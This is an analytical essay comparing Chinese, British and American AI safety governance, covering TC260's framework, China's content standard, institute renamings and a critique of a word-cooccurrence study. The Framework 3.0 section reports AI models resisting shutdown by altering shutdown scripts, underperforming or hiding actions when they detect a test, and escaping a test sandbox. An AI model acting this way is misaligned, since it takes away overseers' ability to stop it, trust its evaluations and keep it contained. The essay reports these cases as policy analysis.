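The Chinese standards committee TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on September 9, 2024, according to a translation by SESEC (2024), a European project that follows Chinese standards. The framework divides risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as biased training data or invented facts. Application risks come from how people use it, and include fraud, cyberattacks and "cognitive warfare", meaning the use of fake content to interfere in another country's affairs. The framework also lists threats to "ideological security", roughly the standing of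 the Party's official beliefs, which is not a category in the American and European documents.

The framework's passage on weapons, by contrast, is very close to President Biden's 2023 executive order. The order concerned AI that makes it easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons of mass destruction, and the framework uses the same four verbs in the same sequence. It also includes the order's next item, cyberattacks on many targets through automated discovery of software flaws. TC260's drafters had probably read the American text, though they added missiles and left out radiological weapons.

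Version 1.0 lists loss of control last among its ethical risks, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children. It says AI could one day copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans". Its remedies for ethical risks, which are filtering data for discrimination and emergency controls for AI in important sectors, hardly match this scenario.

TC260 took extreme risks more seriously in version 2.0 (September 2025). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to a new warning that extremists could obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through models that look up documents as they answer. A new appendix on trustworthy AI starts with human control, and the proposed remedies include "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The committee also addressed models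 that anyone can download for the first time, since criminals can retrain them for their own purposes. It proposed only to assess such models more thoroughly.

The framework's account of how people might lose control of AI also became more detailed. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that version 2.0 describes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which an AI system gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked this scenario to human survival. TC260 also widened the framework to cover AI's effects on jobs and on people's ability to learn and do research for themselves.

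### Version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on September 14, 2026, divides risks into three classes. Inherent risks are technical defects in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks arise when people misuse AI or when AI agents and robots go wrong in use. Derivative risks are AI's wider effects on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

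TC260 promises in its first principle to act promptly against dangers to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. The corresponding 2024 list put national security first, followed by the public interest and individual rights, and did not mention human survival. The new list appears to run from smaller dangers to larger ones, so national security's move from first place to third is weak evidence of a change in priorities.

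A more important change concerns models that disobey. Under inherent risks, next to invented facts and weak safeguards, TC260 warns that a model may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorization in order to finish a task. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box gives examples from industry reports:

- some models refused to stop when told to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue
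- some recognized that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done in order to get a better verdict
- some broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores

TC260 names no company, but the last example fits the Hugging Face break-in. In 2024 the committee treated uncontrollable AI as a future ethical problem. Two years later it treated disobedience as a defect that engineers can look for in existing models and try to fix. It also concluded that such behavior casts doubt on whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests still work.

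Version 3.0 is close to American texts on two kinds of cyberattack, which the United States deals with in separate documents. In the first, a person tells an AI system in ordinary language to carry out a complex attack, the danger that prompted President Trump's order of June 2026. In the second, an AI agent starts an attack on its own while pursuing a legitimate task, which the American industry accord of September 2026 is meant to prevent.

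The Chinese and American governments differ widely on chips. TC260 lists as another inherent risk that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to block the global AI supply chain, which could cut off chips, software, tools and services. Version 1.0 had almost the same item but did not mention services. An engineer would find it odd to call this a safety risk, since a model that nobody can build for lack of chips does no harm. It makes more sense as a security risk, in the sense of "energy security". But the American AI Action Plan treats export controls as a way to protect national security. If the two governments jointly promised to strengthen "AI security", each could therefore keep its promise by working against the other.

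The term "alignment" is also used in two ways. TC260 warns, much as an American researcher might, that a poorly aligned model has not fully absorbed its safety rules. It also warns that false or biased training data can disturb a model's values and lead it to produce illegal information. Chinese law bans a good deal of political speech, so improving a model's alignment in China may make it less likely to deceive its users, less likely to criticize the government, or both.

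The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls version 3.0 a benchmark regulators may follow when supervising products. TC260 names innovation as the first priority, though it also wants a firm lower limit on safety. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on an earlier version, describes the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing to issue new binding laws.

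### What a chatbot must pass before launch

China's binding rules have different priorities. Before a company can legally launch a model in China, it must file the model with the CAC and meet the regulator's standards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project describes the most important of these, a standard for generative AI. The CAC released it in March 2025, and it took effect on November 1.

The standard lists 31 "main safety and security risks" that developers must guard against. Violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official list of values such as patriotism and harmony, come first. These violations include undermining national unity and social stability, promoting terrorism and extremism, and endangering national security. Some of the other risks, such as discrimination, would be familiar to American and EU policymakers.

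Developers have to filter their training data and standardize how they label it. They must also write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every kind of content the service produces in every language it supports, and update it at least once a month. They then ask the model questions from the bank and check its answers. The standard grew out of a TC260 document of February 2024, which required at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable.

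How political the test is depends on the questions. One of the bodies that drafted the standard helped produce a set of sample questions, which is sold as a supplement. According to Colville, these questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratization as a threat to national unity. They can also classify academic research or public art as terrorism or extremism, and negative opinion of China abroad as a national security risk.

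Colville also tried three Chinese chatbots, from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. He asked each in English to recommend exchange programs for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programs and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some programs, along with government-sponsored initiatives. The test was small, with only three models and a few questions, but the answers are what one would expect if developers had trained their models to pass.

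The framework and the standard differ widely on the four questions in the engineering definition of safety, even though both come from bodies under the CAC.

| | Framework 3.0 (2026) | Generative AI standard (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What does it protect? | Rights, the public interest, national security, human survival | Political order first, then other public and private interests |
| Where does harm come from? | Technical defects, misuse, AI's effects on society, foreign export controls | Mainly what a model writes or shows |
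| How much risk is tolerable? | Risks graded by use, intelligence and scale, with no fixed limit | Enough acceptable answers in a test |
| Who decides? | Companies and the regulators of each sector, if they adopt it | The CAC, when a company files its model |

A model that secretly lowered its score on a test of dangerous abilities would be a serious problem under the framework, but it might still do well on the standard's questions about Taiwan.

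### Do Chinese officials share the fear of catastrophe?

The gap between the two documents is central to a dispute among Western researchers. In 2024 Sheehan argued that China was increasingly worried about the extreme risks that Western scientists discuss. He traced the worry from scientists to politicians. In 2021 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Party's Politburo, co-wrote a paper about AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. The authors expected a catastrophe without enough countermeasures. Also in 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry wrote that AI should always be under human control, and President Xi Jinping used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Scientists matter to this argument because, according to Sheehan, senior academics have more say over AI policy in China than business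 leaders do.

In December 2024, companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed a pledge in which they proposed to test models during development. Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, saw a "strong similarity" between the pledge and the safeguards that Western developers had adopted against catastrophic risks.

In July 2025 Colville replied that Western readers were seeing their own concerns in an ambiguous word. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had contributed to the generative AI standard, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the signatories knew about it. In his view, the standard shows that they understood "AI safety and security" to put political control first, with companies helping the Party to enforce it. He also argued that this control is itself dangerous. Some safety researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public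 opinion among the catastrophic risks, so a model that meets the Chinese standard could make the world less safe by their definition.

Colville's evidence about the standard is strong, but the inference from it to the pledge is weaker. A Chinese company has to follow content rules to stay in business, whatever other risks concern its staff. Its engineers can help write questions about Taiwan and also worry that their model might explain how to make nerve gas.

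Sheehan and Singer conceded part of the point three months later. They wrote that China's binding rules on AI had so far come mainly from the government's wish to control politically sensitive content, and they did not expect that to change. The remaining, narrower disagreement is about how much the non-binding documents reveal. Sheehan and Singer believe the framework previews future rules, because China turns such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States does. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and some were in force within about a year. They also argue that the framework is mainly for domestic readers, since TC260 released version 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly, where it could have had an international audience.

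But the standards that Sheehan and Singer cite as finished cover the labeling of AI-generated content, so Colville could fairly say that content came first again. These standards show that the framework can lead to binding rules, but they don't yet show that it does so for loss of control or weapons.

### What has happened since

A 58-page report on AI safety supports Colville on priorities. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that belongs to the industry ministry, published it in November 2025. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT ranks risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control of a very advanced AI a medium-to-low priority. The harm would be very severe, but CAICT considered it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. Data leaks from chatbots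 in certain industries would do much less harm but are much more likely, and CAICT ranked them higher, as a medium priority.

CAICT also observed that foreign safety tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values. Colville had written something similar, but CAICT is an institution inside the Chinese state.

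Although CAICT rated loss of control as unlikely, it still wanted long-term monitoring of the risk and technical preparation for it. The same report included tests, unrelated to socialist values, of 15 Chinese open-source models that write computer code. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and two of the models received a high-risk rating. The report predates the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so its low estimate of the likelihood of loss of control may be out of date.

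Political leaders have since paid more attention to human control. In May 2026 the CAC and other authorities issued guidelines on AI agents that identify "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave final decisions with the user. In July Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should watch its intrinsic and derivative risks. Intrinsic and derivative risks are two of the three classes in TC260's framework, so either Party leaders adopted the committee's terms or the committee took them from Party leaders.

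The strongest statement appeared on November 16, 2026, in *Qiushi*, the Party's main journal of theory. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) first discusses deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and military AI. Qing Yuan then calls it more alarming that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and warns that during an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, which could even threaten human survival. An extract published on the journal's website eleven days later (求是网, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, 2026) repeated the passage word for word.

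jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post adds that some readers may see it as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy. Even so, an editor who thought the subject foolish or politically risky would hardly have printed the passage twice. It is reasonable to conclude that people in the Party can now discuss human extinction by AI openly, which is less than a policy but more than Sheehan could show in 2024.

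People who share a fear may still disagree about the remedy. Two months before the essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development of frontier models and tighter controls on chip exports to China. China's foreign ministry called this "fearmongering", and *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, compared it to a "Cold War script". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) argues that these attacks were mostly about how Amodei had portrayed China. It found that much of China's technology and policy community was skeptical of a slowdown but had not rejected it, and that some influential advisers were interested in the idea. Qing Yuan calls for room for industry to experiment and for safety limits that nobody may cross, but not for a slowdown.

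Sheehan has also qualified his own position. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), a collection of interviews, he says that Americans see every new development as a step toward artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at almost everything, whereas China's political leaders have not reached that conclusion. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly describes them as seeing AI as powerful but governable. If that is right, Chinese leaders may take a model that disables its shutdown script as seriously as Americans do, but regard it as a defect for engineers to repair rather than a sign of more serious problems ahead.

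The evidence since 2025 therefore favors Sheehan and Singer on which risks Chinese officials recognize, and Colville on which ones they regulate most strictly. The agent guidelines of May 2026 are the best sign that officials are beginning to regulate more of the risks they recognize. Other measures did less. According to AI Safety in China, a new AI provision in the revised Cybersecurity Law created no binding duties for developers, and TC260's guidelines on responding to AI incidents did not explicitly address frontier risks. A Chinese diplomat told a UN meeting in August 2026 that the government was accelerating its research into a broader AI law. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at a state academy, has proposed that such a law include a "safety valve" allowing the central government to suspend the development or release of AI that poses extreme risks. If legislators adopted it, concern about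 catastrophic risks would gain the kind of legal force that China has so far given mainly to content control.

Qing Yuan is unusually frank about disagreement between governments. The essay says they agree on broad principles such as AI for good but differ markedly in how they understand fairness, safety and the priority of development, and that their ideas of safety are only partly compatible. It criticizes unnamed countries for treating more and more of AI as a matter of national security and for putting their own security above that of others. To build trust, it proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Governments could work on these without discussing frontier models, which the essay describes as a possible threat to human survival.

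## Why did some governments replace "safety" with "security"?

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a Chinese drafter can leave the meaning open, but English drafters have to choose. In 2023 the British and American governments chose "safety" when they named their new institutes for testing advanced AI models and studying their risks. By the end of 2025 both institutes had dropped the word from their names, and so had the international network that connects such bodies. Governments that sign joint declarations can use the same word for different things, but these renamings may have changed the word and left the work the same.

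Only Britain actually put "security" in place of "safety". The Americans chose "standards and innovation", and the network chose "measurement, evaluation and science".

### The British institute

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document, defines AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms can be deliberate or accidental, can affect one person or the whole world, and include physical, psychological, social and economic harm. The document defines AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. Under these definitions, a terrorist's use of a chatbot to plan a chemical attack counted as a safety problem rather than a security problem.

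The institute planned to test models for four things:

- help for criminals and terrorists, for example with cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or disinformation
- effects on society, including bias, discrimination, loss of privacy and manipulation
- weaknesses in a model's safeguards
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

It was not a regulator. It would not certify any model as safe, and companies would still decide what to release.

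On February 14, 2025, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. The accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the new name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the interior ministry, and it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Kyle promised that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start.

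In 2023 "security" had meant protecting AI systems from attackers, but Kyle used it to mean protecting the country from people who use AI to do harm. The risk of a chemical attack now came under security instead of safety, although the test for it could stay the same.

The promise that nothing would change is harder to accept for bias, which was among the 2023 priorities. Ten days later, Kyle said in a UK Parliament written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit" and that his department handled bias elsewhere, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He and Hogarth may be right about how the staff had spent their time, but the institute's written remit shrank. Critics quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* include Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace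 Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society.

Loss of control remained a concern after "security" replaced "safety". Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of Parliament's science committee that the danger might come not only from malicious people but also "from the models themselves". Engineers who reserve "security" for deliberate attacks would call the latter a safety problem.

Another reason Kyle gives in his letter is that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. Foreign policy probably mattered too. Days earlier in Paris, Vice President Vance had criticized "hand-wringing about safety", and Fortune (2025) observed that Kyle's own remarks struck "a very similar note". The institute also depends on American companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make them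 share their models. The British government therefore had good reason to pick a name that Washington would not associate with policing speech. Kyle's letter and statement don't mention this motive, so it is an inference.

### The American center

The American institute opened under President Biden as part of the standards agency NIST. NIST based the institute's 2024 strategy on the principles that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. On June 3, 2025, President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

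Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", although national security is also the reason for most of CAISI's testing. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), an article for the legal website Lawfare, explains that some Republicans believe "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, for example, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship about race and gender.

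Under Lutnick's instructions, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list does not include loss of control. The words "such as" allow for other risks, though "demonstrable" suggests that Lutnick wanted risks that testers could already show. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 would now be a good argument for adding loss of control.

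Much of this testing began under the old name. The institute set up a taskforce in November 2024 to test models for national security risks, according to NIST's *Fact Sheet* (2024) on the launch of the international network. It covered areas including cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The taskforce was still advising CAISI in May 2026.

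The old institute had published guidance on AI-generated content that covered child sexual abuse material, impersonation and fraud. The official description of CAISI's tasks includes none of these. Britain also replaced "safety" with "security", but it made child sexual abuse and fraud two of the main examples of its new focus.

Lutnick also added tasks that have little to do with preventing harm from AI. CAISI tracks international competition in AI and represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The only added task that an engineer would call security work is examining models from rival countries for foreign influence and for backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a model misbehave.

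### The network

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 to reach a "common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations". In the network's first joint exercise, testers led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1 model for general academic knowledge, made-up facts and ability in several languages, not for risks related to weapons. They found that small differences in method could affect the results, which matters if one government is to rely on another's tests.

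In December 2025 the same ten members became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but does not explain why "safety" was dropped. The new name fits the work of that first exercise. It also allows members to agree on how to run a test without agreeing on its purpose. The British minister for AI spoke of building trust, while NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American aims are to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Despite this difference, the members published a joint list of good practices for automated tests in February 2026.

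### What the institutes test for

The table compares the risks listed in official descriptions of the two national institutes. "Not listed" means that the description omits the risk, though the institute may still have studied it.

| Risk | British institute, 2023 | British institute, from February 2025 | American institute, November 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
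| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Bias | Yes | Dropped | Not listed | Not listed |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse material | Not listed | Added | Guidance on AI-generated content | Not listed |
| Backdoors in foreign models | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Added |

By late 2026 the British institute's research was closer to the founding document than its new name suggests. The research areas on the AI Security Institute's website include cyber misuse and safeguards, but also alignment, ways to control somewhat misaligned models, and models' ability to copy themselves or evade control. The institute also lists how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, a topic that came under effects on society in 2023, so the government did not drop every social harm when it dropped bias.

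In July 2026 the government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute*, the institute's official mission is now to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", wording that includes neither "safety" nor "security".

### Institutes that kept "safety"

Japan, South Korea and India kept "safety" in the names of their institutes, but the word does not show what each institute works on. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that some institutes mainly address immediate problems such as privacy, bias and harmful content, while others put catastrophic risks first. South Korea's institute does some of both. Its mandate includes loss of control, and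 in 2024 South Korea promised $7.2 million over four years for research through the institute on the risks of AI-generated content. Japan's institute included fairness and privacy in its 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety.

India's institute is a coalition of existing organizations rather than a new agency, and India is not a member of the international network. About a year after announcing the institute, which has "safety" in its name, India hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration does not use the word.

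China's counterpart also kept "safety" in its English name. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025, the same month Britain dropped the word. Its Chinese name puts development before *anquan*. Singer and colleagues find that it exists mainly to represent China in international discussions and to advise the government. It brings together universities, state-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry, and its listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. Its leaders have "credibly claimed" government support, but its exact relationship with the state is unclear.

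CnAISDA does not appear to test models itself, but some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the think tank CAICT. Their tests range from whether a model damages China's national image to whether it would help a user make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. They believe the experts involved are sincerely worried about catastrophe, but that the government probably backs CnAISDA mostly because it wants a place in global discussions.

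China's CnAISDA uses the word "safety" and concentrates on catastrophic risks but does no testing of its own, while the American CAISI avoids the word but tests unreleased models for some of the same dangers.

### Is this a retreat from safety?

Kraus argued in August 2025 that liberal democracies were retreating from AI safety, and his main evidence comes from the G7. In 2018 its leaders promised to encourage companies to address safety, security, bias and misuse. The Hiroshima code of 2023 dealt mostly with risk. The leaders' statement of June 2025 does not contain the word "safety". The main problems it raises are the strain that AI puts on power grids and the danger that some people will miss out on the technology. It does not mention risks such as deepfake fraud and AI-assisted biological weapons.

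Kraus sees the same shift elsewhere. Technology companies' 2024 pledge to protect elections from AI expired that December, and nobody replaced it at the next Munich conference. NATO called for adopting new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted some additional risk. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. Kraus also counts the British and American renamings as examples, though he concedes that some might see the British one as largely cosmetic.

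Kraus attributes much, but not all, of this change to the Trump administration. In late 2023, a year before Trump's election, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models. The French company Mistral was then becoming a serious competitor, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that the costs of complying with the AI Act could put the company out of business. Kraus also notes that the G7's early statements on AI, from 2016 to 2018, were mostly enthusiastic. The cautious documents of 2023 and 2024 may therefore have been the exception, written in the shock that followed ChatGPT's release.

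The argument is strongest on governments' joint declarations and the laws they withdrew or delayed, and much weaker on testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could measure dangerous abilities more thoroughly. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements, and earlier partners renegotiated theirs. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) uses "safety" in its headline, but NIST's announcement refers only to security.

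Kraus conceded that cooperation on testing continued but called such examples "increasingly the exception", though they became more common in 2026. President Trump's June order created a voluntary government review of models' hacking abilities, and in September the leading American developers promised him they would monitor whether their models behaved as intended. The word "safety" also returned to the title of an international declaration, the Paris Call, although the United States did not sign it.

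Even so, American reviews cover far less than "safety" did in 2023, and the newest one is largely secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the National Security Agency sets the threshold for a dangerous model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The public may therefore have less reason to trust the results, even if the government tests more models than before.

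Treating AI as a security matter can also make governments less willing to share models with each other. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House wanted to examine new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the British did, "because they're American companies". The administration had dropped the request by October 11, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the *Telegraph*. A second team of testers helps to find dangerous flaws, but if a government also sees the model as a national asset, the team gives more foreigners access to that asset, even when they come from an allied AI security institute.

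## What do systematic comparisons of the texts find?

The names of AI institutes are a poor guide to their work, so comparing governments means reading their documents. But two people comparing documents by hand might choose different passages. Several research teams have tried to reduce this problem by counting words, or by sorting the relevant lines in a fixed set of documents into categories. Their conclusions range from a complete mismatch between governments to agreement on AI's worst dangers.

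### The words around "safety"

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) makes the strongest claim that governments mean different things by "AI safety". Guo and Zhang analyzed official texts from the EU, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They name some of these texts, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but don't give a full list.

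Guo and Zhang assume that a word's neighbors show how a writer understands it. Their software joined fixed phrases such as "high risk" into single units, called tokens, then moved a 15-token window through each text and counted terms as neighbors if they appeared in the same window. They chose that width to match the length of a complex policy clause. In the Chinese texts they tracked *anquan*, which covers both safety and security. The closest neighbors were as follows, with higher scores indicating closer association.

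| Rank | EU, "safety" | United States, "safety" | China, *anquan* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |
| 2 | security (0.319) | reliability (0.342) | evaluation (0.226) |
| 3 | trustworthy AI (0.270) | risk mitigation (0.225) | rights and interests (0.225) |

Guo and Zhang read each column as a different idea of what AI is. In their view, the EU treats AI as a product that somebody must certify, the United States as a system that engineers should make more dependable, and China as part of the country's infrastructure, which must not disturb social order. They had predicted all three patterns. Their readings of the EU and China fit the laws fairly well, since most of the AI Act is product regulation and China's binding rules mainly control content.

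### Working out the European score

The scores are values of normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance. P(x) is the share of windows that contain one word, P(y) the share that contain the other, and P(x,y) the share that contain both:

NPMI = log₂ [ P(x,y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ] ÷ −log₂ P(x,y)

If two words are unrelated, the score is 0, because the fraction in square brackets is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Dividing by −log₂ P(x,y) keeps the score between −1, for words that never appear in the same window, and 1, for words that always appear together.

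In the European texts, 1,626 windows contain "safety", 975 contain "health" and 715 contain both. Guo and Zhang do not give the total number of windows, but it is the only unknown left in the formula, and their score implies about 7,440. The calculation then runs:

- "Safety" is in 21.9% of windows and "health" in 13.1%.
- By chance, both would be in 21.9% × 13.1% = 2.9% of windows, or about 213.
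- They are in fact together in 715 windows (9.6%), which is 3.36 times as many.
- The logarithm of 3.36 to base 2 is 1.746, and −log₂ of 0.0961 is 3.379.
- 1.746 ÷ 3.379 = 0.517.

This result rests on plenty of text, because "safety" occurs 154 times and "health" 83 times. But the AI Act's purpose clause calls for protection of "health, safety, fundamental rights", and a law that repeats such a phrase will often place the words close together. Listing both words also suggests that the drafters did not think safety simply meant health. The score therefore shows that the two words belong to the same list, but it does not show that one explains the other.

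### An American result that may rest on one sentence

When a 15-token window moves through a text one token at a time, a single occurrence of a word in the middle of the text appears in 15 windows. In the American table, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 windows. "Safety" also appears in 14 of the windows for "robustness" and 12 of those for "reliability".

The two closest neighbors of "safety" in the American texts may thus owe their rank to one occurrence each, possibly in the same sentence. Guo and Zhang do not discuss this possibility, which is inferred from their counts, but another of their tables supports it. That table lists 49 terms from the American network, including some that occur only six times, but not "robustness" or "reliability".

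One sentence is too little evidence of how a country understands safety. If a single drafter had chosen another adjective, the American column would have had a different heading and perhaps a different theory. The next two terms, "risk mitigation" and "auditor", each appear in 30 windows, as they would if each occurred only twice. The first American neighbor with more than 100 windows is "product", an idea that Guo and Zhang associate with Europe. It shares a window with "safety" about twice as often as expected by chance in the American texts, and about one and a half times as often in the European texts.

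The American sample is also small. A window that moves one token at a time produces roughly one window per token, and the American scores imply only about 2,010 windows. Biden's executive order alone is many times longer than 2,010 tokens. The terms in the published table add up to more than 1,900 occurrences, so Guo and Zhang probably removed most other words before applying the window. If they did, a 15-token window could cover several sentences of the original text instead of one clause.

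### Comparing across languages

The Chinese result has a firmer basis than the American one. "Stability" is in 135 windows, so it must occur at least nine times, and 128 of those windows contain *anquan*. But *anquan* appears in about 37% of all Chinese windows, and the formula gives low scores to rare words that appear near very common ones. "Rights and interests" never appears without *anquan* nearby, yet it scores only 0.225. In the European texts, "health" scores 0.517 although more than a quarter of its windows do not contain "safety". The scores can therefore rank words within a column, but they do not show that Europeans link safety to health twice as strongly as the Chinese link *anquan* to stability.

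Translation also complicates the comparison, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In the European texts, "security" is the second-closest neighbor of "safety", but it could never appear as a neighbor of *anquan*. A fairer test would treat "safety" and "security" as one term in English too, and check whether the three columns still looked so different.

Guo and Zhang call *anquan* a "super-node" that ties technical terms to political ones, but it has the same number of links in the Chinese network as "safety" has in the American and European ones (a score of 0.286 in each). Guo and Zhang also calculated how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others, the usual measure of a bridge. *Anquan* scores 0.051, about the same as "safety" in the American network (0.050) and less than in the European one (0.093). The main bridges in the Chinese network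 are "R&D" (0.298) and "algorithm" (0.286).

### Are governments regulating different things?

Guo and Zhang draw a much larger conclusion from these patterns, "structural incommensurability". Two measurements are commensurable if a rule converts one into the other, as with miles and kilometers. They argue that no such rule exists for AI safety, because the documents measure different things. European officials ask whether a product respects health and rights, American officials ask how likely a system is to fail, and Chinese officials ask whether a service threatens social stability.

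On this view, diplomats can read one another's texts and agree on principles in good faith, but problems arise later because the shared term triggers a different procedure in each country. Other scholars attribute fragmentation to rivalry between the great powers, weak international institutions or governments' choice of different policy tools. Guo and Zhang reply that all three explanations rest on the mistaken assumption that governments are regulating the same thing. They expect little from universal standards and would prefer ways of translating between systems.

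A European certificate for software that detects strokes would give a Chinese regulator almost no information about how a chatbot answers questions on Taiwan. A Chinese filing would not help a European hospital either, and more laboratory work would not change this.

The word counts are weak evidence for it, though. The three sets of texts contain different kinds of document, and a statute about selling products will use different words from a president's instructions to his agencies. One kind of text can also dominate the results. The core terms that Guo and Zhang identify for China are "generated content", "labeling", "content" and "identifiers", which is the vocabulary of a rule on labeling AI-generated content. Those for the United States include "education", "employment" and "finance", but "finance" occurs only six times.

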